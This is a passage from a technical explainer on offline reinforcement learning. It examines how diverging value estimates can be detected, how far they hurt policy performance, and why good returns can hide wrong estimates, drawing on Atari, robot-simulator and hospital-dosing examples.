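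A value estimate and the return it is compared with must use the same discount factor. Simulator scores are often undiscounted, which can make an overestimate look like an underestimate. A policy that collects a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps has a score of 100, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its return is 63.4. An estimate of 90 is below the score but almost 27 too high.

The average return is itself uncertain. If returns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 20, an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 6, so a gap of 5 may be due to chance.

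A hospital can compare value estimates with actual returns only for its staff's own policy, because its records show how patients' stays went under that policy alone. If an estimate trained for that policy matched those returns well, this would be some evidence that the network and its settings work, but it would not test the estimates for doses the staff never gave.

### Disagreement between networks

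Another approach is to train several networks and measure how much their estimates differ. Researchers can repeat the training with different seeds, or train an ensemble, which is a group of critics trained together. BEAR, one of the batch algorithms that the Atari benchmark describes, calculates the variance of an ensemble's estimates and trains its actor to avoid actions with high variance.

Where there are few records, the estimates depend more on each network's starting parameters. If three networks value a dose at 20, 55 and 90, the records are clearly not enough to determine its value. Agreement is less informative, because networks of the same design can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, such as upwards towards the highest dose. For example, estimates of 149, 150 and 151 agree closely, but all are above the ceiling.

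Two networks can also produce different value estimates but select the same action, or the reverse. d3rlpy can calculate how often two trained policies select the same action. This agreement rate might matter more to a hospital than the spread in Q-values. If two runs that differ only in their random seed select the same dose for 60 per cent of charts, the dose for the other 40 per cent depends on the seed.

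### The Bellman error

The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which is the estimate for an action minus the average, over possible outcomes, of the reward plus the discounted next estimate. For a single transition, the difference is called the temporal-difference error. In the first worked update on the ward, it was 40 − 50.5 = −10.5.

This measurement seems ideal for batch learning, because it needs no simulator and the true value function has a Bellman error of zero everywhere. But a small error does not mean that the estimates are nearly right, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* Let Δ be the value error and ε the Bellman error. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so subtracting them from both sides leaves only the errors:

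ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the policy's action in the next state. If every estimate is 100 too high and the discount is 0.99, the target is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the errors in the target average out and the size of the Bellman error is again 1, even though the value error is now 1 rather than 100.

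At this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 along the policy's own path can mean an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. This is a serious weakness for detecting divergence, which tends to push many estimates in the same direction, so most of the value error cancels in the Bellman error.

The Bellman error is even less reliable when records are missing. Suppose that all rewards are 0 and that the records contain a step from state A to state B, but not the action that the policy would take in B. Estimates of 99 for A and 100 for B satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, since 0.99 × 100 = 99. The error on the records is then zero even though both true values are 0, because no record constrains the network's estimate for the unobserved action in B.

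Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They took a well-trained policy for each of five simulated robots and collected data with increasingly noisy versions of it. They then compared a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which trains towards targets from a frozen copy of its own estimates. On the noisiest data for the humanoid robot, direct minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, against 484 for FQE. Yet the value estimates from direct minimisation were off by 63 per cent of the average true value, compared with 10 per cent for FQE. FQE had the smaller value error on every noisy data set. Outcomes in the simulations were not random, so chance in the next state cannot explain the result.

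In these experiments, when the data came from the policy itself, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error among networks trained by the same method. It did not work for comparing methods or for judging estimates from incomplete data.

When an algorithm uses a target network, its training loss is an even weaker guide to divergence, because the loss compares the estimates with a frozen target. In the two-state example, the loss could fall to zero before every refresh of the target while the estimates nearly doubled each time.

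Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues later defended a more limited use of the Bellman error in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023), arguing that part of its bad reputation comes from poor measurement. Suppose that a dose leads equally often to a state worth 60 and one worth 40. A correct estimate reflects the average of 50, but the target from each transition differs from that estimate by 9.9 after discounting. The mean squared temporal-difference error is therefore 98 even for a perfect estimate. Zitovsky and colleagues correct for this by training a second network to predict the average target, then comparing the Q-values with its predictions on records held back from training.

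The method was used to choose among 100 trained networks for each data set from three Atari games, and a smaller number for Pong. On Breakout, its top five choices averaged 81 per cent on a scale where 0 is the worst five policies and 100 the best five. Choosing by raw temporal-difference error averaged 64 per cent. The method needed a lot of computation, almost a week on six high-end graphics processors for each Atari data set.

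The method also needs at least one candidate with a low Bellman error. In a four-state example where every candidate had a high error, the one with the lowest error had a return of 0.185, while the best had 0.953. This condition is often impossible to verify from records alone, according to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023). When Liu and colleagues applied their own version of the Bellman error to early checkpoints on Breakout, it tended to favour the networks with the least training. They suggest this is because small estimates also have small errors.

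The 18-decision ward with a single reward at the end is an extreme case. A network that outputs 0 for every chart and dose has no error at the first 17 decisions and an error of at most 1 at the last. Its mean squared error is at most 0.056, even though it has learned nothing.

### Graphs that hide divergence

A graph can hide part of what was measured. The Atari benchmark by Fujimoto and colleagues shows the spread between runs as a shaded band, which they cut off at 100 to keep the graphs readable. A standard deviation of 100 therefore looks the same as one of a million.

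Without a cut-off, a single run with diverging estimates stretches the axis until all the others look flat. Yue and colleagues split one comparison into two graphs for this reason, and used logarithmic axes for some of their growth curves. A logarithmic axis shows every tenfold rise as the same distance, but it cannot show zero or negative numbers, so downward divergence needs a separate plot.

Averaging over seeds is another common way to hide divergence. If three runs end at 500, −460 and 20, their average is 20, which looks normal. Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this in their experiments with the hopping robot by drawing every run as a thin line, with the average in bold. Medians can hide just as much. One graph by van Hasselt and colleagues shows the median across 57 games, which would stay below the ceiling even if the estimates in 28 of the games were far above it.

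A designer can also build the ceiling into the network, for example by passing its output through an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100. Every estimate then stays within the possible range and passes the ceiling check, but the function's input can still diverge. An input of 7 gives an estimate of 99.91 and an input of 14 gives 99.9999, so a plot of the estimates would barely change when the input doubled. With a bounded network, it therefore makes sense to plot the input as well, along with the share of estimates close to either limit.

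### What the software records

Researchers can overlook divergence because they never set their software to measure it. In d3rlpy, the training function's setting for extra measurements is empty by default. An example on the package page trains on data from the hopping robot and tracks only the policy's score in the simulator. Another example, in the *Metrics* documentation, adds the average value estimate and the temporal-difference error.

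The built-in measurements in d3rlpy do not include the largest or smallest estimate, or any comparison with a ceiling or floor, though users can add their own. According to notes in the library's source code, a very large average estimate over all states suggests overestimation, while a large average over initial states suggests high returns. Without a ceiling or a measured return, it is hard to know whether a high value reflects overestimation or high returns.

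Of the measurements below, only the comparison with Monte Carlo returns requires somebody to run the new policy.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can miss | Works without running the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Q-value during training | Steady drift and large swings | A few extreme estimates, or errors that cancel | Yes |
| Largest and smallest Q-values against the ceiling and floor | Impossible estimates | Wrong estimates inside the possible range | Yes |
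| Gap between estimate and Monte Carlo return | Errors of any kind, including those inside the range | Errors in states that the runs never reach | No |
| Spread across seeds or an ensemble | Actions whose value the records do not settle | Errors that all the networks share | Yes |
| Large threshold or overflow | Extreme growth | Everything short of it | Yes |
| Bellman error | Estimates that do not fit the ones that follow | Errors shared by successive estimates, and actions missing from the records | Yes |

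## Do policies with diverging values perform worse?

Policies with diverging value estimates usually score worse in experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. It is harder to tell how much the divergence itself lowers the scores, because gaps in the data can cause both divergence and poor performance.

### Two learners and one set of records

Much of the interest in diverging values as a warning sign comes from experiments that Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2019. The experiments used DDPG and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards.

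In their concurrent test, two DDPG learners trained side by side for a million steps. One controlled the robot, with a little random noise added to its actions, and stored every transition. Both trained on these transitions with the same algorithm and network design, but started from different random parameters. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran each policy for ten episodes without noise and averaged the rewards.

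The learner that controlled the robot had highly stable value estimates. The passive learner's estimates diverged, and its policy did much worse in all five trials. If the two were equally good, the chance of the passive learner losing all five would be 1 in 32.

The most likely explanation for the gap between the two learners is that only the active learner could correct its overestimates by acting on them. The passive learner started from different parameters, so it probably overrated different actions, and the records held few examples of those. Poor records can't explain the gap, because the same records were good enough to train the active learner.

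Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on 57 Atari games with a version of DQN. Their two learners trained on the same batches in the same order, and the passive one again generally did much worse. The gap narrowed when the active learner took more random actions, which added examples of moves its policy would not normally make.

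Fujimoto and colleagues also trained DDPG on Hopper using all the data a learner had collected over a million steps of exploring with heavy noise. Despite this wide coverage, the value estimates were still highly unstable, and the policy did much worse than the one that had collected the data.

Expert data did not help either. The researchers trained 15 DDPG policies, kept the best five as experts and recorded a million transitions from each. A new learner trained on these records soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn. The records showed how to do the task well, but an expert's records contain few bad actions and so give little evidence against them.

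DDPG did learn from a fixed batch in two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm, where 5,000 steps of random actions covered enough of the possibilities. Hopper is harder, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that it is still small compared with real-world problems. Its physics are also deterministic, unlike a patient's response to a drug.

The researchers ran the three Hopper tests again with BCQ, their own algorithm, which considers only actions similar to the recorded ones. Its value estimates were highly stable, and its policy matched or beat the behaviour policy every time. (On the expert data, simply copying the expert worked even better.)

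BCQ has a setting that limits how far the policy may move away from actions that resemble those in the records. When Fujimoto and colleagues loosened this limit on expert data, the value estimates became less stable and the scores fell. Because they changed only this setting, the result is better evidence of a link between unstable estimates and low scores than a comparison between two different algorithms would be. But a looser limit also gives the policy more freedom to choose bad actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of the value estimates.

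### Nine games and a single source of data

Fujimoto and colleagues used an Atari benchmark to test whether the same problem occurs when a program has only a few actions to choose from. For each of nine games, they partly trained a DQN online, for 10 million steps, and then had it collect 10 million new transitions without further learning. It acted randomly 20 per cent of the time in about four out of five episodes and almost never in the rest, so the data contained both its best play and some exploration.

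Five algorithms trained on these records, with three random seeds each:

- DQN
- QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average
- REM, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates
- KL-Control
- a version of BCQ for tasks with a short list of actions

The first three algorithms, which have no special protection against extrapolation error, did poorly. QR-DQN was the best of them, but it generally scored below the noisy policy that collected the data. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the poor results to unstable value estimates. Too little training is an unlikely cause, since the batch learners made four times as many updates as the online DQN.

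BCQ had the highest score in all nine games, and its value estimates were stable. But in most games it only matched the partly trained DQN playing without noise. It had learned to imitate the better play in the records and rarely improved on it.

KL-Control's results are the most interesting for judging whether divergence causes poor performance. It often began well and then failed, and its score dropped at the same time as its value estimates diverged downward. It performed well in Enduro and Seaquest, the two games where its estimates stayed stable. The algorithm and its settings were the same in every game, so differences between algorithms cannot explain this pattern. Its good starts also show that it could learn from the data.

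However, the published curves are averages over three runs, so even when the two averages move together, they don't show whether the run with the worst estimates also had the worst score. Separate curves for each run, like those Fujimoto and colleagues drew for Hopper, would have shown this.

Other researchers got much better results from standard algorithms on Atari. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used all of the transitions that a DQN had recorded while learning to play, about 50 million per game. On a scale where the fully trained online DQN scores 100, QR-DQN scored 118.9 and REM 123.8, although neither had a constraint to keep it close to the recorded behavior. Plain DQN, trained on the same data, did worse than the online DQN in all but a few games.

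These results are compatible with the benchmark because they came from very different data. The dataset had five times as many transitions, collected from a long series of policies that ranged from a beginner's to a skilled player's, so the training records included many bad moves and their consequences. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that their own data are closer to practice, where a system generally runs one policy for a fixed period.

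It is unclear whether the size or the variety of the data made the difference. Ostrovski and colleagues gave their passive learner a larger store of past transitions, which helped somewhat but mostly delayed its decline. They also made an exact copy of a trained network and let only the copy continue learning, using data from the frozen original. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance fell rapidly, even though it had started with a good policy and all the data came from that same policy. This suggests that a steady supply of data from one good policy is not enough to maintain performance.

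### 336 versions of DQN

The largest survey of diverging values is by van Hasselt and colleagues, who trained online, so their results are only indirect evidence about fixed batches. They combined four ways of calculating the target with three numbers of steps before bootstrapping, seven ways of sampling past transitions and four network sizes, for a total of 336 settings and 57,456 runs.

The four targets differ in which network chooses the next action and which estimates its value. In plain Q-learning, the network in training does both, and the rate of soft divergence (estimates that pass the value ceiling but stay finite) was 61 per cent. In inverse double Q-learning, an older, frozen copy chooses the action and the network in training estimates its value. The rate there was 33 per cent. Double Q-learning reverses these roles, and its rate was about 10 per cent. Using the frozen copy for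 both was also among the more stable options.

Other design choices mattered too. The rates in the table are for plain Q-learning, and the last column describes scores across all the targets.

| Change | Runs with soft divergence | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| From one step of real rewards to ten before bootstrapping | 94% to 21% | Higher |
| From small networks to larger ones | 53% to 67% | Higher |
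| From uniform sampling to strongly favouring transitions with large errors | 52% to 77% | Lower |

The researchers plotted value estimates against performance using 1,008 points, one for each setting and replication. Each point shows the median score over the 57 games and the median of the largest estimates. Points below the value ceiling had high scores more often, while many of those above it had impossibly high estimates and low scores. Training curves for Alien and Ms Pac-Man also show high estimates alongside low returns.

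There were exceptions, including some plain Q-learning runs that played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. Larger networks also went against the general pattern, diverging more often but still scoring higher. The best setting used a large network, uniform sampling, ten steps of real rewards and plain Q-learning, which had the highest overall rate of divergence of any target.

Divergence and poor performance are correlated, partly because some settings affect both. Using ten steps instead of one in each update makes divergence less likely, but it also speeds up learning because a reward ten steps ahead can reach the current estimate in one update instead of ten. The runs were short, at about 20 million frames each, so faster learning would have raised the scores even if no estimate had diverged. Strongly favouring transitions with large errors could also harm learning in ways other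 than divergence, for instance by making the program train too much on a few unusual moments.

The estimates that recovered after passing a million came from online learners, whose new data may have helped bring the estimates down. However, estimates in the two-state example with an extra parameter recovered without new data, so a batch learner's might sometimes recover too. Counting on this would be unwise, given how often DDPG's estimates kept diverging on Hopper.

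### Does stopping the divergence restore the score?

If diverging values were the main reason for poor performance, preventing the divergence should largely solve the problem. Ostrovski and colleagues tried this by training their passive learner on the active learner's targets instead of targets calculated from its own value estimates. Both learners therefore received exactly the same sequence of inputs and targets.

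The passive learner's estimates were then no higher than the active learner's. But its performance improved only a little, and it still learned properly only in the easiest games, such as Pong. With its own targets, it had strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games, but it had performed poorly in many more. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. They think the root cause is a flexible network that extrapolates badly from data with gaps.

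A policy can fail without any large errors in its value estimates, because an error only has to be big enough to rank the wrong action first. Suppose that holding a patient's dose is worth 50 and raising it is worth 40. If the staff almost never raised the dose in such cases, the network might estimate the value of raising it at 51. The policy would then raise the dose, even though every estimate is well below the ceiling and most are nearly right. In the Atari experiments, the active and passive learners preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the states tested, averaged over the games.

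Fujimoto and colleagues also found stable value estimates but poor scores on Hopper when they trained groups of four and ten networks on expert data. Their policy chose the actions on which the networks agreed most, but it strayed from the expert's actions.

Stopping the divergence can greatly improve performance when the estimates collapse. Qiao and colleagues tested this by changing only the critic's optimizer. They used TD3+BC, an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying close to the recorded actions. On the pen-turning data for the robot hand, training with Adam collapsed. The return fell sharply, and the final score was −4.1, slightly worse than a random policy. With the modified optimizer, the final score was 83.1.

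The new optimizer also raised the scores of all six algorithms on every one of the nine sets of walking and running data, which held only 10,000 samples each. TD3+BC gained the most, with its average rising from 29.6 to 66.1. IQL's average also rose, from 47.3 to 53.6, even though IQL learns only from actions in the records and so avoids one of the main sources of runaway estimates. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with preventing divergence.

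The more stable optimizer made little difference on some tasks. When the robot hand had to move a ball to a target, scores stayed below 1 with either optimizer. On the human pen data, another algorithm, ReBRAC, scored 105.4 with Adam and slightly less, 102.5, with the more stable optimizer. A more stable optimizer cannot make up for an algorithm's failure to learn a skill from the data, and it helps little where training already works.

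A stabilising change can lower the score. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained a simulated walking robot online, with large networks and four updates for every new transition. They stopped any run whose critic loss passed 100 million or whose average value estimate passed a million. Of 32 ordinary runs, 17 broke one of these limits within 80,000 steps. When they repeated the runs with the same seeds and added layer normalisation to the critic, none broke either limit in that time.

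In 15 of the 32 pairs, neither run broke a limit, so the returns of the two critics can be compared without the collapsed runs. The median return near the end of training was 84.8 with layer normalisation and 251.7 without it. Training was short, and the normalised critic might have caught up later. Still, choosing by stable estimates alone would have favoured the worse policy in this comparison.

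### Early growth and the best score

The same experiments by Bu and colleagues show that the answer depends on when performance is measured. In 64 runs with the walking robot, they recorded how fast the value estimates grew during the first 10,000 steps of learning. Fast growth was a good predictor that a run would soon break a limit. All three runs that did so within 40,000 steps were among the six with the fastest early growth.

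Yet early growth had almost no correlation with the best return a run achieved at any point (+0.14, which could easily be due to chance). A run can reach its best policy before its estimates diverge, much as KL-Control did on several Atari games. The two kinds of run look similar when compared by their best return, but the policy left at the end of training may be far worse.

One long run with another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, supports the same conclusion. Its average value estimate grew past 1,000 without breaking either limit, and by 200,000 steps its return had fallen to less than half its earlier best. The researchers could keep the best version because they could test the policy in a simulator. With only a fixed set of records, nobody would be running the policy, so there would be no returns to show when to stop training.

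### Overestimation without runaway growth

Value estimates can be linked with poor performance even when they do not grow without limit. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. On 31 simulated tasks, they compared online learners with passive ones that trained on the online learners' data. The online learners generally did better.

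For four of the tasks, estimates can be compared with measured returns. The passive learners consistently predicted high returns even when their policies earned little, and their errors stayed larger than the online learner's throughout training. The link between overestimation and poor performance was weaker when a four-legged robot had to run using camera images. One passive learner overestimated its returns on that task, but its performance seemed to suffer less.

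The measurements are rough. Each true value came from a single run, and the results are averages over three seeds. In a task where a robot arm picks up and moves an object, even the online learner's error was larger than the true value. Chen and colleagues question whether value error is the best measure for this kind of algorithm.

In their maze experiment, the online learner had visited the places along its final route a median of 650 times in the stored data. For the routes of the two passive learners, the medians were only 54.5 and 37. The passive learners' policies led them into places that the records hardly covered, where both the learned model and the choice of action became less reliable. Thin data can therefore cause both bad estimates and bad decisions, even before either makes the other worse.

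Two other recent studies found that reliable estimates went with good performance, though the evidence is thinner. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) compares one batch algorithm's estimates with measured returns on three data sets, using four seeds. The gap between estimates and returns shrank during training on all three. It was steadiest on a Hopper data set where performance was also stable. But the study rescaled both quantities before comparing them, so it is harder to tell how far the original estimates were from the returns.

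*Robo-ValueRL* (2026) tests several ways of training a value estimate for robots that insert chips and take apart blocks. Its measures include whether the estimates rise consistently as the robot makes progress and whether they respond to mistakes. The version that did best overall on these measures also had the highest success rate on both tasks. This supports checking value estimates before the resource-intensive stage of policy training, but two tasks and a few versions are too few to show much about how often such a check would pick the wrong version.

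## Can returns look acceptable while the value estimates are wrong?

Returns can look acceptable even when the value estimates are wrong, because a policy that always takes the action with the highest value estimate uses only the order of the estimates. If the order is right, the policy can achieve a good return even when every estimate is far above any return possible in the task.

### Order and magnitude

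Suppose the true value of holding a patient's dose is 10 and the true value of raising it is 8. A network that estimates 1,010 and 1,008 still leads to the right choice, although its estimates are about a hundred times too high. Both contain the same error of 1,000, which cancels when the policy compares them.

Let Q₁ be the true value of the better action and Q₂ that of the other, with errors e₁ and e₂ in their estimates. The policy chooses correctly if Q₁ + e₁ is greater than Q₂ + e₂, which means that

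e₂ − e₁ < Q₁ − Q₂

The two errors have to differ by less than the true gap, which is 2 here. If the error for raising the dose were 1,003 instead of 1,000, its estimate would be 1,011, above the other action's 1,010, and the policy would raise the dose. That extra error is only 0.3 per cent of the estimate. With more than two actions, the condition has to hold between the best action and each of the others.

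Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that any strictly increasing transformation of the estimates, not just a constant shift, leaves the choice from a finite list unchanged. If a network multiplied true values of 10 and 8 by 100, the estimates would be 1,000 and 800, and it would take a much larger extra error to reverse their order. The risk arises when the estimates rise together and the gap between them stays small. In the 32-bit number format that many networks use, neighbouring numbers near a billion are 64 apart, so two estimates of that size cannot differ by 2.

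This probably explains why some of the Atari runs by van Hasselt and colleagues scored reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000. The researchers inferred that the actions were ranked roughly correctly, but did not measure the ranking. The estimate and the score are both medians over 57 games, so at least 29 games had estimates that high and at least 29 had scores that good, but as few as one game may have had both.

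Some algorithms depend on the size of the value estimates as well as their order. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) introduced Diffusion-QL, which trains a policy to generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Training favours both recorded actions and actions with high Q-values, and it balances these two goals by dividing the Q-values by their average size. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 8, the average is 9 and the gap of 2 counts as 0.22. If both estimates are 1,000 too high, the same gap counts as only 0.002, so the policy does little more than imitate the records.

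IQL weights each recorded action by how far its Q-value is above or below V, a separate estimate for the state as a whole, so an error of 1,000 in both Q and V does not change the weights. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses the same differences to compare trained critics without running a policy. The resulting scores may help predict which critic will produce the better policy, but a critic whose estimates were all 1,000 too high could score as well as an accurate one.

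### Why the errors seldom cancel

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, accept that a uniform overestimate might do no harm, but argue that in practice the errors differ between states and actions. In one demonstration, they fitted curves to the true values at a few sampled states. The errors were larger where the samples were farther apart, even though the data contained no noise.

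Through bootstrapping, an error that is harmless in one state can cause a wrong choice in the state before it. Suppose that holding the dose leads to a state worth 50, while raising it leads to a rarely recorded state worth 46. If every estimate in the rare state is 10 too high, the policy still picks the right dose there. But one step earlier, the target for holding is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 and the target for raising is 0.99 × 56 = 55.4, so the policy wrongly raises the dose. For the policy to choose well, the errors must therefore be similar across states as well as across actions.

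Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver trained DQN online on six Atari games and found that its value estimates ended well above the returns its policies earned. In two games the overestimation was extreme, and scores fell when it began. Double DQN, which adds double Q-learning to DQN, had more accurate estimates and learned much more steadily.

*RankQ* (2026) directly tests whether critics rank actions correctly, using a robot that stacks cubes. It measures how often a critic gives successful actions higher values than four kinds of worse ones, such as random actions and noisy copies of good ones. The critic that learned only by bootstrapping had the lowest accuracy and improved most slowly. Telling a successful action from a random one is easier than choosing between two doses that a doctor might reasonably give.

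### States that the test did not reach

A simulator score tests the order of the estimates only in the states the policy visits during the test, so the order can be wrong elsewhere without affecting the score. If the estimates for the two doses are near 1,000 and their true values differ by 2, the errors must stay within 2 of each other to rank the doses correctly for every new patient, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

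*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) shows how much new states can matter. The researchers trained IQL policies on six data sets, then let them keep learning online. As training went on, they measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's in three groups of states: those in the training data, those in data held back from training, and those the policy reached when it ran.

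In many of the tasks, online learning reduced only the error in the states that the policy reached. That error was also the best predictor of performance. The study measured errors in actions, not in the order of Q-values, but the implication for testing is similar. A policy that chooses well throughout the hospital's records may still choose badly once its own decisions lead to situations missing from the records.

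### A good score may not last

In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must get through a maze and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Its score is the percentage of runs in which it succeeds. Yue and colleagues trained Diffusion-QL on records from one of the large mazes and varied how strongly training pulled the policy towards the recorded actions.

With a weak pull, the policy reached a decent score, then its value estimates diverged and its score dropped to zero. With a very strong pull, the score stayed at zero throughout, because the policy copied poor records too closely to get out of the maze. (KL-Control's scores on several Atari games also started well and then collapsed.)

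Researchers usually save copies of the networks, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and whether a published result shows such a collapse depends on which checkpoint they score. The table gives Diffusion-QL's success rates for three ways of choosing a checkpoint. The first two columns of results come from Wang and colleagues, and the last from Yue and colleagues, who reran the published code with ten seeds.

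| AntMaze data set | Best checkpoint, found by running the policy | Checkpoint chosen from the records alone | Average of the last ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 96.0 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| U-shaped maze, diverse | 84.0 | 66.2 | 69.5 |
| Medium maze, play | 79.8 | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 82.0 | 78.6 | 6.4 |
| Large maze, play | 49.0 | 46.4 | 1.6 |
| Large maze, diverse | 61.7 | 56.6 | 4.4 |
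| Average | 75.4 | 69.6 | 29.6 |

The overall averages of 75.4 and 29.6 understate the drop in the harder mazes. In the four medium and large ones, the average falls from 68.1 for the best checkpoints to 3.1 for the last ten. The training curves from the large maze make diverging estimates the likely explanation, although low final scores do not prove that the estimates diverged in all four.

Choosing the best checkpoint also favours lucky results. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50 per cent and researchers tested 20 checkpoints on 100 runs each, the best result would average about 59 per cent. The maximum over noisy value estimates is too high for the same reason. Researchers do not always report how many tests they ran. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work on this problem by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who show how each algorithm's performance changes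 with the number of online tests allowed for tuning.

The middle column of results suggests that researchers can sometimes tell when to stop training without running the policy. Wang and colleagues tracked the cloning loss, which measures how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones. They stopped training when this loss rose and kept the checkpoint with the second or third lowest loss, because the lowest would favour plain imitation. This rule needed no simulator and averaged 69.6, much closer to 75.4 than to 29.6.

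The rule does address the problem, at least for this algorithm on these mazes. But Wang and colleagues found it by comparing the loss with scores from running the policy. They also describe the loss as a lagging indicator, so performance may already be falling by the time the loss rises. A hospital could apply the rule to its own records, but it would have no such scores to check whether the rule still worked.

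### When someone reads the number

People may also use the estimate itself as a forecast. Suppose that the ward's staff earn an average return of 9, and that a new policy has a true value of 10 but an estimated value of 1,010. The true gain is 1, but the estimate implies a gain of 1,001. If the change costs money or carries risks, the hospital needs to know the size of the gain, which it can't work out from the order of the doses.

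Wrong value estimates can also lead to choosing the worse policy. Suppose policy A is worth 10 and its network's estimate is 1,010, while policy B is worth 12 and its network's estimate is 15. Each network may still rank the doses perfectly for every patient, because an error shared by all the doses cancels when they are compared. But the two networks have different errors, which don't cancel when the policies are compared, so picking the policy with the higher estimate would select A.

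*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) judged policies by their average Q-value at the start of an episode. It compared this value with the average discounted return in the records, −1.36, and assessed each training run at the step where the two were closest.

This comparison would show that an estimate of 1,000 is wrong. But −1.36 is the return earned by the people or program that produced the records, and a new policy is usually meant to do better. If the new policy would earn −0.50, a correct estimate would look 0.86 too high, and a wrong estimate of −1.36 would look exactly right.

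A separate off-policy evaluation method could replace the learner's own estimate, but this does not remove the difficulty. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one such method, fitted Q evaluation, has its own settings, which still need online tuning.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

There is good evidence that a policy can perform well without accurate values. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies for the hopping robot after replacing all the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. The resulting values were unrelated to hopping forwards, or even favoured the opposite. Yet with an algorithm called ATAC, the policies often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards.

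Li and colleagues attribute this to cautious algorithms combined with helpful data. Many batch algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they give low values to actions that might lead outside the records. On Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long episodes in the records come from robots that stayed upright. A policy that avoids unfamiliar situations for as long as possible therefore has to keep the robot upright, whatever the rewards.

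In a small grid world, the pessimistic algorithm used a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action appears in the data. An action that appears 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of one that appears once. The recorded episodes stopped early whenever the player touched lava, and the algorithm reached the goal with all three kinds of wrong reward. Plain cloning failed because an action can be common in the data and still lead to a place where the records end.

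Whether returns stay acceptable under wrong rewards depends on the data. In HalfCheetah, every recorded episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length does not indicate quality, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or behaviour cloning. Wrong rewards also did more damage when the records came from a varied mix of policies, because a policy could stay within such data in many ways, some of them bad. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a simulated walking robot.

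Li and colleagues warn that the bias in the data can also work against what the user wants. On a hospital ward, a short record might mean that the patient recovered quickly or died, so a policy that favoured long records could favour long stays.

These experiments weaken the case for trusting value estimates on the basis of a good score. If an algorithm scores just as well with the rewards reversed, its score is no evidence that it has learned the right values. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a comparison, which would help to detect this. The experiments do not show that diverging values are harmless, however. The values in them were wrong for the task, but pessimism still made unfamiliar actions unattractive, whereas diverging estimates are usually highest for actions that the records do not cover.

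### Is value learning the main obstacle?

Park and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, that researchers may be trying to fix the wrong part of the system. In 15,488 runs across eight simulated environments, they separately varied the amounts of data used for the value estimates and the policy. They also used different methods to train policies from the same value estimates.

The method of training the policy often mattered more than the method of learning the values. On one walking task, using the same kind of value estimate, the policy scored 99 when it was trained to copy recorded actions in proportion to their apparent quality, and 191 when training moved its actions directly towards higher values while keeping them near the records. The second approach matched or beat the first in 15 of 16 comparisons. The main exception to the overall pattern was a large AntMaze task with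 long routes and rare rewards, where value learning mattered more.

But the study covered only algorithms that learn values without using the new policy's actions, which removes a major cause of runaway estimates. It found that other problems often matter more once the values are reasonably stable. The method that performed best also relies more heavily on the value estimates, because it follows their slope towards actions that are not in the data.

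Lin and colleagues rely even less on the critic. They train a policy to imitate the records, sample several actions from it and take the one with the highest estimated value, so the critic only has to rank a few plausible options. On 30 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate with an IQL critic from 47.9 to 68.5 per cent.

A plain Q-learning critic, with no protection against overrating unrecorded actions, sometimes worked very well. It reached 87 per cent on a puzzle that a robot arm solves by pressing buttons, compared with 28 per cent for the original form of IQL and 1 per cent for imitation alone. But on a maze task for a simulated humanoid, it failed completely on three of the five goals.

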